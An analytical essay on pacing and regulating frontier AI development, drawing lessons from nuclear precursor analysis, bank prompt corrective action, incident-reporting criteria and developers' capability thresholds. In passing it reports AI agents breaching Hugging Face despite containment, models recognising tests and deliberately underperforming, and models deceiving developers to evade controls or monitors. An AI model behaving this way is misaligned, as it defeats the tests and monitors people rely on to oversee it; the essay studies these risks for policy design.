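Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models, because a longer delay before a rival finds out lets the cheating company build a larger lead. Armstrong and colleagues find that information is dangerous, but in their model teams choose once and can't respond to one another. Companies that can respond need to know whether their rivals have slowed down. A regulator could perhaps avoid both problems by checking every company's compliance while keeping the details of its capabilities confidential.

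In *Racing to Ruin*, companies race until disaster if each thinks the other is probably the type that never stops. If they trust each other moderately, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each company is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

### The calls for a slower pace

In September 2026, several chief executives said publicly that the industry should slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have. Next, democratic countries and their companies would agree on standards and limits. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

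Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for an industry body that would test models before release. Mark Zuckerberg was less convinced and implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. ETV Bharat reported that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns.

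These statements are consistent with a coordination problem, but they are weak evidence of one. A company gives up little by saying that everyone should slow down, and it may win goodwill or hold back a rival. Better evidence comes from actions that slow a company's own work, such as OpenAI's pauses in training or Anthropic's later promise to try a 14-day waiting period before using new models in its research. Lifland estimates that such a wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. One holdout could also undo a joint slowdown, since the others would fear losing to it.

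Competition law is a further obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow development as a plan among competitors to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, may forbid. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman said companies needn't wait for a waiver before starting work.

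Andrew Ferguson, chair of the responsible regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He feared they wanted to protect themselves from new competitors, though he said this was his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. The administration joined in the criticism in October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

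Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down can look a lot like a cartel. But the objection is stronger against a private agreement than against a speed limit set by law. Under a legal limit, each company would obey the government instead of making a deal with its rivals, and officials could write the rule so that it didn't burden small developers. The large companies might still have too much influence over the rule.

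By the end of November, Amodei was calling for legislation that would include audits, limits on using AI to build better AI, and measures to control the pace of development (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported much of this but doubted that the requirements for risk reports, testing and audits would have enough enforcement power behind them. Weak enforcement matters because a company has little reason to obey first if it doesn't expect its rivals to face any penalty.

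### Races between states

A national regulator can't halt a foreign developer, so halting American developers might just let a Chinese company take the lead. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason, and wants to preserve the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

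*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence between states. It argues that a state seeking sole control of the most powerful AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals' measures could escalate from spying to covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, much like an enforcement pyramid without a regulator. This threat does not depend on being able to punish the winner of a race, because rivals would act before anyone had won.

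Critics doubt that states could judge the right moment. Unlike a missile launch, a rival's progress towards a decisive advantage may not be visible, so a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. States could also hide or disperse their computers. Sabotage might only delay a project, while an attack on a data centre could start a war. These objections are serious, especially because a mistaken attack on another country would probably be harder to put right than a mistaken halt by a domestic regulator.

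States may have less reason to race than this proposal assumes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that governments may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If the United States and China agreed on a limit, each would have to enforce it against its own companies. A government would then lose less by halting a company that broke the limit, because the rival country's companies would be under the same limit.

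## How have nuclear and bank regulators acted on warning signs?

To act before a catastrophe, a regulator needs an observable sign of danger and a rule for how to respond. American nuclear and bank regulators have had both for decades. They escalate in steps based largely on the condition of the plant or bank, so they can intervene before anyone is harmed. Their record is mixed. In 2002, a nuclear plant with top safety ratings turned out to have a hole in its reactor lid, and in 2023 Silicon Valley Bank collapsed while still in the highest category of financial health.

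### Measuring a near miss

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began studying accident precursors in the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its first major report, published in 1982, covered events back to 1969, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

Nuclear plant owners must report certain faults and unplanned shutdowns. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that a national laboratory screens 100 to 200 of these reports a year and discards about 85 percent. For most of the rest, an analyst uses a computer model of the plant that includes the combinations of failures that could damage the reactor's core. The analyst enters the equipment failures that occurred and calculates the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too,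 which is called the conditional core damage probability.

Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power, and one of its two emergency generators doesn't work. If the other generator has a 2 percent chance of failing, and the crew then has a 10 percent chance of not restoring power in time to prevent core damage, the conditional probability of core damage is 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 500. The NRC gave the same figure for a similar event at the Catawba plant in South Carolina in 1996, when a faulty breaker kept one generator disconnected for almost two and a half hours.

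If equipment was broken but no accident had begun, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A generator that fails its monthly test may have been broken since it passed the previous one. If the other generator was out for maintenance for five days of that month, the analyst also includes the risk of having neither generator on those days.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) classes an event as a precursor if the probability of it leading to core damage is at least one in a million. A precursor is "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000, and the NRC must report significant precursors to Congress. The NRC recorded 149 precursors in one decade. As of 2024, it had found no significant precursor since 2002.

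These figures let the NRC rank near misses by how close they came to disaster. No outsider can yet do this for the 80 incidents that California alleges at OpenAI. The NRC also counts events regardless of fault, even if the owner broke no rule and the missing equipment was out for planned maintenance.

### From a coloured finding to a response

The precursor programme measures danger, but the NRC decides how to respond to a plant through the Reactor Oversight Process, which it has used since 2000. The process uses inspectors' findings and nearly 20 indicators reported by the plant's owner to cover seven areas of safety and security, according to a review by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that monitors nuclear safety (UCS, 2011). Each result gets a colour, and a table called the Action Matrix links the colours to the NRC's response. The table below shows the usual response to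 a single finding about reactor safety.

| Colour | Added probability of core damage | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Routine inspections continue, and the owner fixes the problem |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Inspectors check whether the owner has found and corrected the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Inspectors examine the causes more widely |
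| Red | 1 in 10,000 or more | A team inspects safety across the plant, and the NRC may issue orders |

Several lesser findings can have the same effect as a more serious one. The matrix also has a column for unacceptable performance, and the NRC does not allow plants in that column to run.

This is an enforcement pyramid in which the hazard largely determines the starting point. It partly answers Karen Yeung's objection that regulators may be too lenient with a cooperative firm whose conduct is dangerous. The early steps are mostly inspections. The NRC doesn't normally fine owners for findings in this process, but it considers fines if a violation was wilful, interfered with regulation or actually affected public health and safety. An owner therefore has less reason to hide a fault than it would if every finding led to a fine.

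A coloured inspection finding requires a failing by the owner, whereas the precursor programme does not require one. To give a fault the right colour, inspectors must also notice it and understand what it means.

### The hole in the reactor lid

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant in Ohio. The water that cooled its reactor contained boric acid, which leaked through cracked tubes in the reactor's steel lid and corroded the metal for at least four years. After the NRC introduced colour ratings in 2000, the plant received only green ones until workers discovered the damage.

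Inspectors had seen many signs of a leak. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's auditors, reports that workers cleaned acid off the plant's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, although the coolers had rarely needed cleaning before. Acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times. In 1999 reports, inspectors noted rust particles in the monitors' filters and called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel". An official at FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, said that in 2000 he had shown an inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember them, but said he wouldn't have thought them significant at the time.

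The leak was also below the NRC's limit, which allowed plants to lose up to one gallon of cooling water a minute from unidentified sources. That limit was set in 1973 using the best measuring technology of the time. FirstEnergy later estimated that the tube beside the hole had leaked at a fortieth of that rate. A separate rule banned any leak through the lid, but nobody had confirmed one.

In spring 2001, the NRC learned of large cracks in similar tubes at a plant in South Carolina. That August, it asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or justify waiting. Inspecting the tubes required shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March.

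NRC staff thought Davis-Besse was probably leaking, since all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes. They drafted an order to shut it down, but officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to enforce the ban on leaks, and they couldn't get that proof without shutting the plant down to inspect it. After the NRC told FirstEnergy about the draft order, the company offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, and have an operator ready to start emergency cooling by hand. The NRC accepted. One of its officials regarded such measures as "window dressing", and the agency later learned that the operator would have other duties.

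The NRC estimated a one in 50 chance per year that a tube would fail and a one in 370 chance that a failure would damage the core. Multiplying these gave a core damage risk of about one in 18,500 per year, which the agency converted to one in 200,000 for the extra seven weeks. (The arithmetic gives about one in 140,000.) Even a risk of one in 200,000 was ten times the level suggested in NRC guidance for temporarily relaxing a plant's safety requirements. Officials replied that the risk would last only seven weeks and that they had allowed much higher risks elsewhere.

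The estimate was also too low. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had considered cracks that might break a tube but not corrosion, a danger French regulators had recognised years before. France had required extensive inspections of the tubes, and Japan had replaced its most vulnerable lids before finding any cracks.

In March 2002, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid and found that the acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through six inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which had bulged and begun to crack, still held back the pressurised water. The NRC later estimated that the lid would have lasted another two to 13 months. Its precursor analysis put the conditional core damage probability at six in 1,000. This figure was about 1,200 times the NRC's estimate for the seven-week delay, although it also included other faults.

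The delay probably made little difference, because an inspection in December would have found almost the same hole. Most of the danger had built up while inspectors treated the acid and rust as maintenance problems. But the decision shows how reluctant the NRC was to close a plant. In its first 28 years, it had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after control room staff were caught sleeping on duty. The agency's inspector general concluded that officials had largely wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this, and it had kept too few records for GAO to settle the question.

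The NRC acted firmly once the hole was discovered. It kept the plant shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million in repairs, operations and replacement power. But it rejected two of the auditors' recommendations, which called for a clearer procedure for deciding on shutdowns and a better way to detect declining safety. It argued that its shutdown guidance was sufficient and that looking for early signs of decline would involve it in managing the plants. In NRC (2004), a letter to the auditors, the agency complained that their draft was unbalanced and said it had to rely on owners for accurate information. FirstEnergy had wrongly recorded that workers cleaned the lid in 2000.

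### When a bank runs short of capital

American bank regulators have less choice about the final step, closing a bank. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) explains that Congress created a system called prompt corrective action in 1991 to correct the weak oversight during the bank failures of the 1980s. Regulators must restrict a bank as its capital falls, and must normally close it if too little is left.

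Capital is roughly what a bank's owners would have left if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. A bank with $100 million of assets and $92 million of debts has $8 million of capital, or 8 percent of its assets. If it loses $4.5 million on bad loans, its capital falls to $3.5 million, or 3.7 percent of its remaining assets, and the bank becomes undercapitalised.

The table gives two of the measures in GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) and summarises what follows. The first compares a bank's capital with its assets, giving safer assets less weight, and the second compares capital with all assets equally weighted. Regulators also use narrower measures and tightened some of them in 2015.

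| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of all assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Less than 8% | Less than 4% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Less than 6% | Less than 3% | Stronger measures, such as a forced sale of shares or new managers |
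| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | 2% or less, on a stricter definition of capital | Closure, normally within 90 days |

A bank that fails any one of the measures drops out of the top two categories and becomes undercapitalised. Regulators don't have to prove that it broke another rule or that its managers were at fault. They can miss the 90-day deadline only if the bank's main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agree that another course would cost the insurance fund less.

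The deadline makes the threat of closure more credible. Officials told GAO that it helped state regulators close banks despite pressure to wait, and gave the FDIC time to find buyers. They also said that banks held extra capital to stay above the thresholds, which is the kind of deterrence the pyramid is meant to produce.

### Losses after 2008

The financial crisis was the first serious test of prompt corrective action, and the results were disappointing. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse, and 270 of them failed. Each failure cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first becoming undercapitalised, and the fund's median loss on those was 29.1 percent. After adjusting for the banks' finances, GAO found that prompt corrective action might have reduced losses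 by one to three percentage points, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

This comparison may understate the benefits, because it covers only banks that failed. A bank that raised capital early to avoid restrictions wouldn't appear in it. Of the undercapitalised banks that didn't fail, 46 closed or merged at little or no cost to the fund and 30 recovered well enough to leave the FDIC's list of problem banks, but 223 were still in trouble.

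Much of the trouble was that a bank's capital ratio falls late. Borrowers miss payments before the bank records a loss, and the bank may be beyond rescue by the time the ratio drops. Nearly half of the banks that failed after becoming undercapitalised did so within two quarters. Bad loans, shortages of assets that a bank could sell quickly and heavy lending to one sector were warning signs one or two years ahead.

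Regulators often saw these signs. More than 80 percent of the banks that failed had been on a watch list, for more than a year on average. But regulators could choose whether to act on the early signs, and in many cases did nothing or waited until the bank was about to fail or run short of capital. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and the regulators broadly agreed.

An earlier trigger would also flag more healthy banks. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 banks will fail within a year, and a new trigger flags 27 of them along with 5 percent of the others, or about 49 healthy banks. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged banks would have survived anyway. That might be acceptable if a flag led to an inspection or a limit on dividends, but a flag would be a poor reason to close a bank.

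### Silicon Valley Bank

Low capital was still the trigger for regulators to act when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. As rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Accounting rules let the bank value most of them at what it had paid, because it said it would hold them until they matured. By the end of 2022, it had about $15 billion of losses that its capital ratios did not reflect, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity.

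On 8 March, the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed to raise money. Most of its deposits exceeded the insured limit, so customers had good reason to leave quickly. They withdrew about $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the day after that, when California's banking regulator closed the bank. The bank had counted as well capitalised until then, so none of the restrictions in the table had applied. The FDIC initially expected the failure to cost its fund about $20 billion.

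Supervisors had known the bank had problems. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as at similar banks. It concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank became as it grew, and were too slow to make it fix the weaknesses they did find. The run took only two days, which was too fast for a 90-day deadline to help.

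### Mandatory and discretionary triggers

At both Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank, regulators could choose whether to act on early warnings, but the strongest measure depended on evidence that came too late. NRC officials wanted proof of a leak before they would close a reactor, and the law did not require regulators to close a bank until its capital was almost gone.

The NRC estimates how likely an accident would have been, which takes expert judgment, and it has wide discretion over whether to close a plant. Bank regulators calculate ratios from a bank's accounts and must by law take specified actions when the ratios fall. The banking rule is harder for a reluctant official to avoid, but the ratios may precisely measure the wrong thing. Discretion lets an official respond to a danger that the ratios don't measure, although it didn't help at Davis-Besse, where inspectors saw the acid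 and rust but didn't recognize the danger. Mine-safety officials made a different mistake at Upper Big Branch, where a computer program left out some of the mine's citations.

Rules could improve enforcement by making mild responses mandatory at the first signs of trouble and leaving regulators more discretion over severe ones. For example, a rise in bad loans could automatically trigger limits on a bank's growth. For dangers like the one at Davis-Besse, the lack of an inspection could trigger action. If a rule had closed any vulnerable reactor whose owner hadn't inspected it by 31 December, the NRC would not have needed proof of a leak to shut the plant.

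The two industries also differ in how much harm a mistake can do. Bank regulators use prompt corrective action to limit losses to an insurance fund, and the fund can recover from hundreds of bank failures. The damage from a severe nuclear accident could be much harder to repair, which is a reason to accept more false alarms at reactors than at banks.

### What made early action possible

The NRC could estimate the risk of a near miss because it had many reactors to study. There were 104 in 2004, many of which had been running since the early or mid-1970s. Engineers had years of data on how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and had worked out in the 1970s how such failures could combine to melt a core. The agency also had inspectors based at every operating plant. Bank regulators could study hundreds of bank failures to learn which figures give early warning. Regulators of AI developers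 have none of these advantages to the same degree, so it is harder for them to choose which precursors should trigger action.

The nuclear model failed to detect corrosion, and the resident inspectors did not recognize the significance of what they saw. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) warns that in some industries, precursor data such as near misses may be too weakly related to major accidents to support enforceable limits, though the data can still help regulators and companies judge whether their safety measures are working.

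Both systems have come under pressure to ease their requirements. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite many of its rules and revise the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce unnecessary burdens. The agency issued a new edition of its assessment manual, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), on 14 May 2026. In October 2025, two federal bank regulators proposed that examiners issue formal warnings mainly about problems likely to cause serious financial harm. Supporters argued that examiners had spent too much time on procedure, and Silicon Valley Bank's long list of warnings partly supports that argument. But the change could discourage examiners from raising a problem before its effect on the bank's finances is clear.

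## Which warning signs could trigger action against an AI developer?

A regulator of AI developers would also need triggers, conditions fixed in advance that require or permit it to act. Unlike nuclear and bank regulators, it would have no long record of failures to base them on, so nobody can check which signs come before a catastrophe.

The easiest warning signs to check are lapses in a company's precautions, such as failing to run a required test. Signs that a model itself is dangerous are harder to interpret and may produce many false alarms. They can justify more testing or a short pause, but rarely punishment.

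### Seven candidates

The table lists seven possible signs, roughly in the order in which they could appear.

| Warning sign | Earliest point | How a regulator might learn of it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large training run | Before training | Notice from the company, chip purchases, power use | Weak evidence of danger |
| Missing safeguard | Before training or release | Inspection | Someone must first decide which safeguards are necessary |
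| Skipped or failed evaluation | During training | A missing or worrying test report | A dangerous model may pass |
| Dangerous capability | During training | Test results, mostly the company's own | Tests can miss it or raise false alarms |
| Suppressed report | Once staff find a problem | A whistleblower, or a search of company records | It may never come to light |
| Containment failure | During training or testing | The company's logs, or a victim | Harm may follow within days |
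| Theft of model weights | Once the weights exist | The company's security team | Nobody can be sure of recovering every copy |

Outsiders can estimate training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because a large run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, depends on such thresholds, while the company's own safety framework does not. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which companies must report and test. But it is a poor reason to stop a developer's work, because two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do and in how well their developers control them.

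A missing safeguard or a skipped test is easier to act on because officials don't have to judge how dangerous the model is. If the imaginary developer Marlow Systems had to file its weapons test results before launch and didn't, an official would know by launch day. A failed test reveals more about the model, but its reliability depends on the quality of the test.

A containment failure is stronger evidence because the AI system has already done something its developer meant to prevent. It may also leave time to act. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July attack through its newer monitoring system, the monitor raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, although OpenAI already knew what the attack looked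 like.

If a developer's model weights are stolen, a regulator would do more good by warning the police and the likely targets than by suspending the developer's licence. A suppressed report is mainly evidence of how the company's managers behave. Of the warning signs listed, it is the best reason for punishment, because hiding a known danger is rarely an accident.

### Why not wait for confirmed harm?

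Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether rules for reporting AI incidents would catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They wrote eight criteria, drawing on the EU AI Act, SB 53 and older schemes in public health, finance and aviation. They applied these criteria to ten incidents, asking what evidence would have been available at each step, and varied the facts to see when the result changed. Under the criteria, five incidents called for an international response, two called for an alert to other countries, and three were discarded.

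Under one criterion, which Gomez and colleagues based on the World Health Organization's rules, three kinds of event call for an immediate response whether or not anyone has been hurt: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. The WHO rules similarly require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

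Gomez and colleagues mainly argue that nobody sees the whole sequence of events. A developer may notice that its model helped someone make a weapon, but it can't see what the person does next. The police may discover the attack without knowing about the conversation. A law that requires a report only after confirmed harm relies on a company that can't confirm it. Gomez and colleagues would therefore act before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and when nobody can see both the danger and its result.

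By their reading, SB 53 and the EU AI Act mostly trigger action too late. SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. The only trigger they found in SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

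The argument is convincing and doesn't depend on the ten incidents. But it is hard to know when severe harm is likely. Most people who ask a model about pathogens will never attack anyone, so a regulator could rarely show that a particular conversation would probably have led to an attack.

Gomez and colleagues also object to judging incidents one at a time. European rules require financial firms to combine computer failures that share a cause, while SB 53 refers to "a single incident". Under the European approach, if one fault caused many of the 80 incidents that California alleges at OpenAI, the company would have to report those incidents together, even if each was minor.

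Gomez and colleagues chose the test incidents and applied the criteria themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. Two of the discarded incidents also suggest gaps in the criteria. They excluded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. A regulator following the same rule might ignore a precursor until the police had finished investigating. They also excluded an allegation that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, because the AI system had not contributed to the attack. But a regulator would want to know if a company had failed to pass on a warning.

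### A score modelled on bank supervision

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from bank regulation to score the models that developers use internally, which are often the most capable. In the first part of the system, company staff, outside testers and researchers report dangers to a government office, which passes the reports to specialists who have already prepared responses. In the second, three measures determine how strictly the company must control each model.

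The first measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the model's training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning how many systems and people it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 represents the most autonomous model in the industry for A and the most widely used for R.

The second, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave. Each tester's hours count for less if the tester works for the developer or has limited access to the model:

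CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)

The third, the Alignment Robustness Score, also runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, for example during long tasks or when someone tries to trick it.

Mehta uses an imaginary research agent, Model X, as an example. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and his best estimates of its autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15. Because the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, he uses the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25, which gives an ECAR of 6.4 × 10²⁵. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the model, but most of those testers work for the company, so he counts only 588 weighted hours.

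| Measure | Model X | Standard for the strictest tier |
|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| CRTH | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

Model X belongs in the strictest tier and meets neither of that tier's standards. The company would have to restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to the software pipeline, add no new users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation. These requirements would apply without proof that the company broke a rule. Model X is in the strictest tier because of the company's secrecy. On the best estimates alone, its ECAR would have been 3.15 × 10²⁵, which is below that tier. This gives companies a reason to be open, which a fine for each incident does not.

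The requirements would tighten when AI was advancing quickly across the industry and relax when progress slowed. A model that crossed a dangerous-capability threshold would immediately face stricter controls.

Nobody has tried the system. Mehta chose the numbers for illustration and proposes exercises to calibrate them. He assumes the large companies would comply, and notes that the American agencies he has in mind have no power to demand these reports. He also raises the objection that such scores could give false assurance, since they are estimates based on other estimates.

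Two features of ECAR look risky. First, a model confined to an isolated test has almost no reach and so gets a very low score, yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be confined. Mehta would set a minimum value of R for very capable models, and their scores in such tests would depend heavily on that minimum. Second, ECAR measures autonomy relative to the industry's most autonomous system. If a rival released an agent twice as autonomous, Model X's score would fall by half to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it would leave the strictest tier without becoming any safer.

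### The developers' own thresholds

Many developers already have their own triggers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. The most common concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine policies had conditions for halting plans to release a model, and eight for halting development.

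OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels. The company promises not to release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it must sufficiently reduce the risk during development too, even if it plans no release. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it can help a novice make a known weapon, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches its critical levels, and in April 2026 it added more levels to track in some areas.

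OpenAI's highest threshold had its first real test on 7 August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited this result and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for urgent work on monitoring and containment. The new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing required, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, two days before the restricted release began, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

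OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on a result it was unsure of, unlike the officials who wanted proof of a leak at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. But only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release, and OpenAI set the threshold, ran many of the tests and decided when its safeguards were good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI may have had to work out much of that response while a model was approaching the threshold.

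OpenAI has since made its process stricter. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It also confirms that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

### What a positive test can justify

Suppose that 1 percent of training runs produce a dangerous model, and that a test flags 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 runs, ten are dangerous, and the test flags eight of those. It also flags 99 of the 990 safe runs. So only eight of the 107 flagged runs, about 7 percent, are dangerous.

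The flag is still useful, because a flagged model has about a 7 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 percent before testing and about 0.2 percent after a clear result. But a regulator that revoked a licence after every flag would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

Whether a response is worthwhile depends on its cost. If a six-week stop costs $500 million, stopping all 107 flagged runs costs $53.5 billion, or about $6.7 billion for each dangerous run. The stops are worth that cost if each dangerous run would otherwise cause an expected loss of $10 billion, the figure used earlier for a risky release, and if a stop prevents most of that loss. Closing a company after each flag, at a cost of $100 billion each time, would make sense only if the expected loss from each dangerous run were more than $1.3 trillion.

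A short stop also leaves time for a second test. If that test is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, it will flag about six of the eight dangerous runs and ten of the 99 safe runs that the first test flagged. Nearly 40 percent of the runs flagged twice would be dangerous, which could justify a much longer stop. But the second test would also clear one or two dangerous runs, so a regulator should be slow to let it overrule the first.

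Developers complete far fewer than 1,000 large runs a year. With 20 runs, the test would raise about two false alarms a year and catch a dangerous model about once every six years. The industry could probably tolerate two unnecessary stops a year. The bigger problem is that, with so few cases, it could take decades to learn whether the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models.

A warning sign alone doesn't justify a fine, because the company may have obeyed every rule. But if the company skipped a required test or hid the result, the regulator can punish it without determining how dangerous the model was.

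### Models that recognise tests

The example assumes that a dangerous model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked which were which. In a random pair of one test transcript and one real one, the best model rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Mehta cites earlier research showing that models can deliberately perform badly on tests they recognise.

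If dangerous models did this in half the cases where they would otherwise have been caught, the test in the example would catch only four of the ten. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) notes that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so finding a dangerous capability is stronger evidence than failing to find one.

Regulators can partly avoid this problem by using signs the model can't influence, such as whether the company has tested it and protected its weights. They can also ask whether the company can monitor the model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared thresholds for the industry, with the requirements for crossing the first one focused on monitoring. A company that couldn't show that its monitors reliably detect unsafe behaviour would have to wait, without anyone needing to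 prove that the model was dangerous. However, a model that recognises tests might also behave differently when it knows that someone is monitoring it.

### Who sets the thresholds?

Developers can change the thresholds they write. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework "a living document", and the company was rewriting it in August 2026 while Astra was close to the highest level. Mehta reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite replaced earlier commitments to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Some revision is necessary as people learn more about the risks, but a company has the strongest motive to loosen a threshold when a model is about to cross it.

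SB 53 addresses part of this problem by requiring large developers to include their thresholds in the safety frameworks they publish, and to follow those frameworks. But each company still chooses its own thresholds, and California doesn't approve them first, as a government would in Ayres and Braithwaite's second pyramid. The EU's code of practice for developers goes a little further by requiring measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A regulator could also let companies tighten a threshold at any time but loosen it only with permission, and never for a model already in training.

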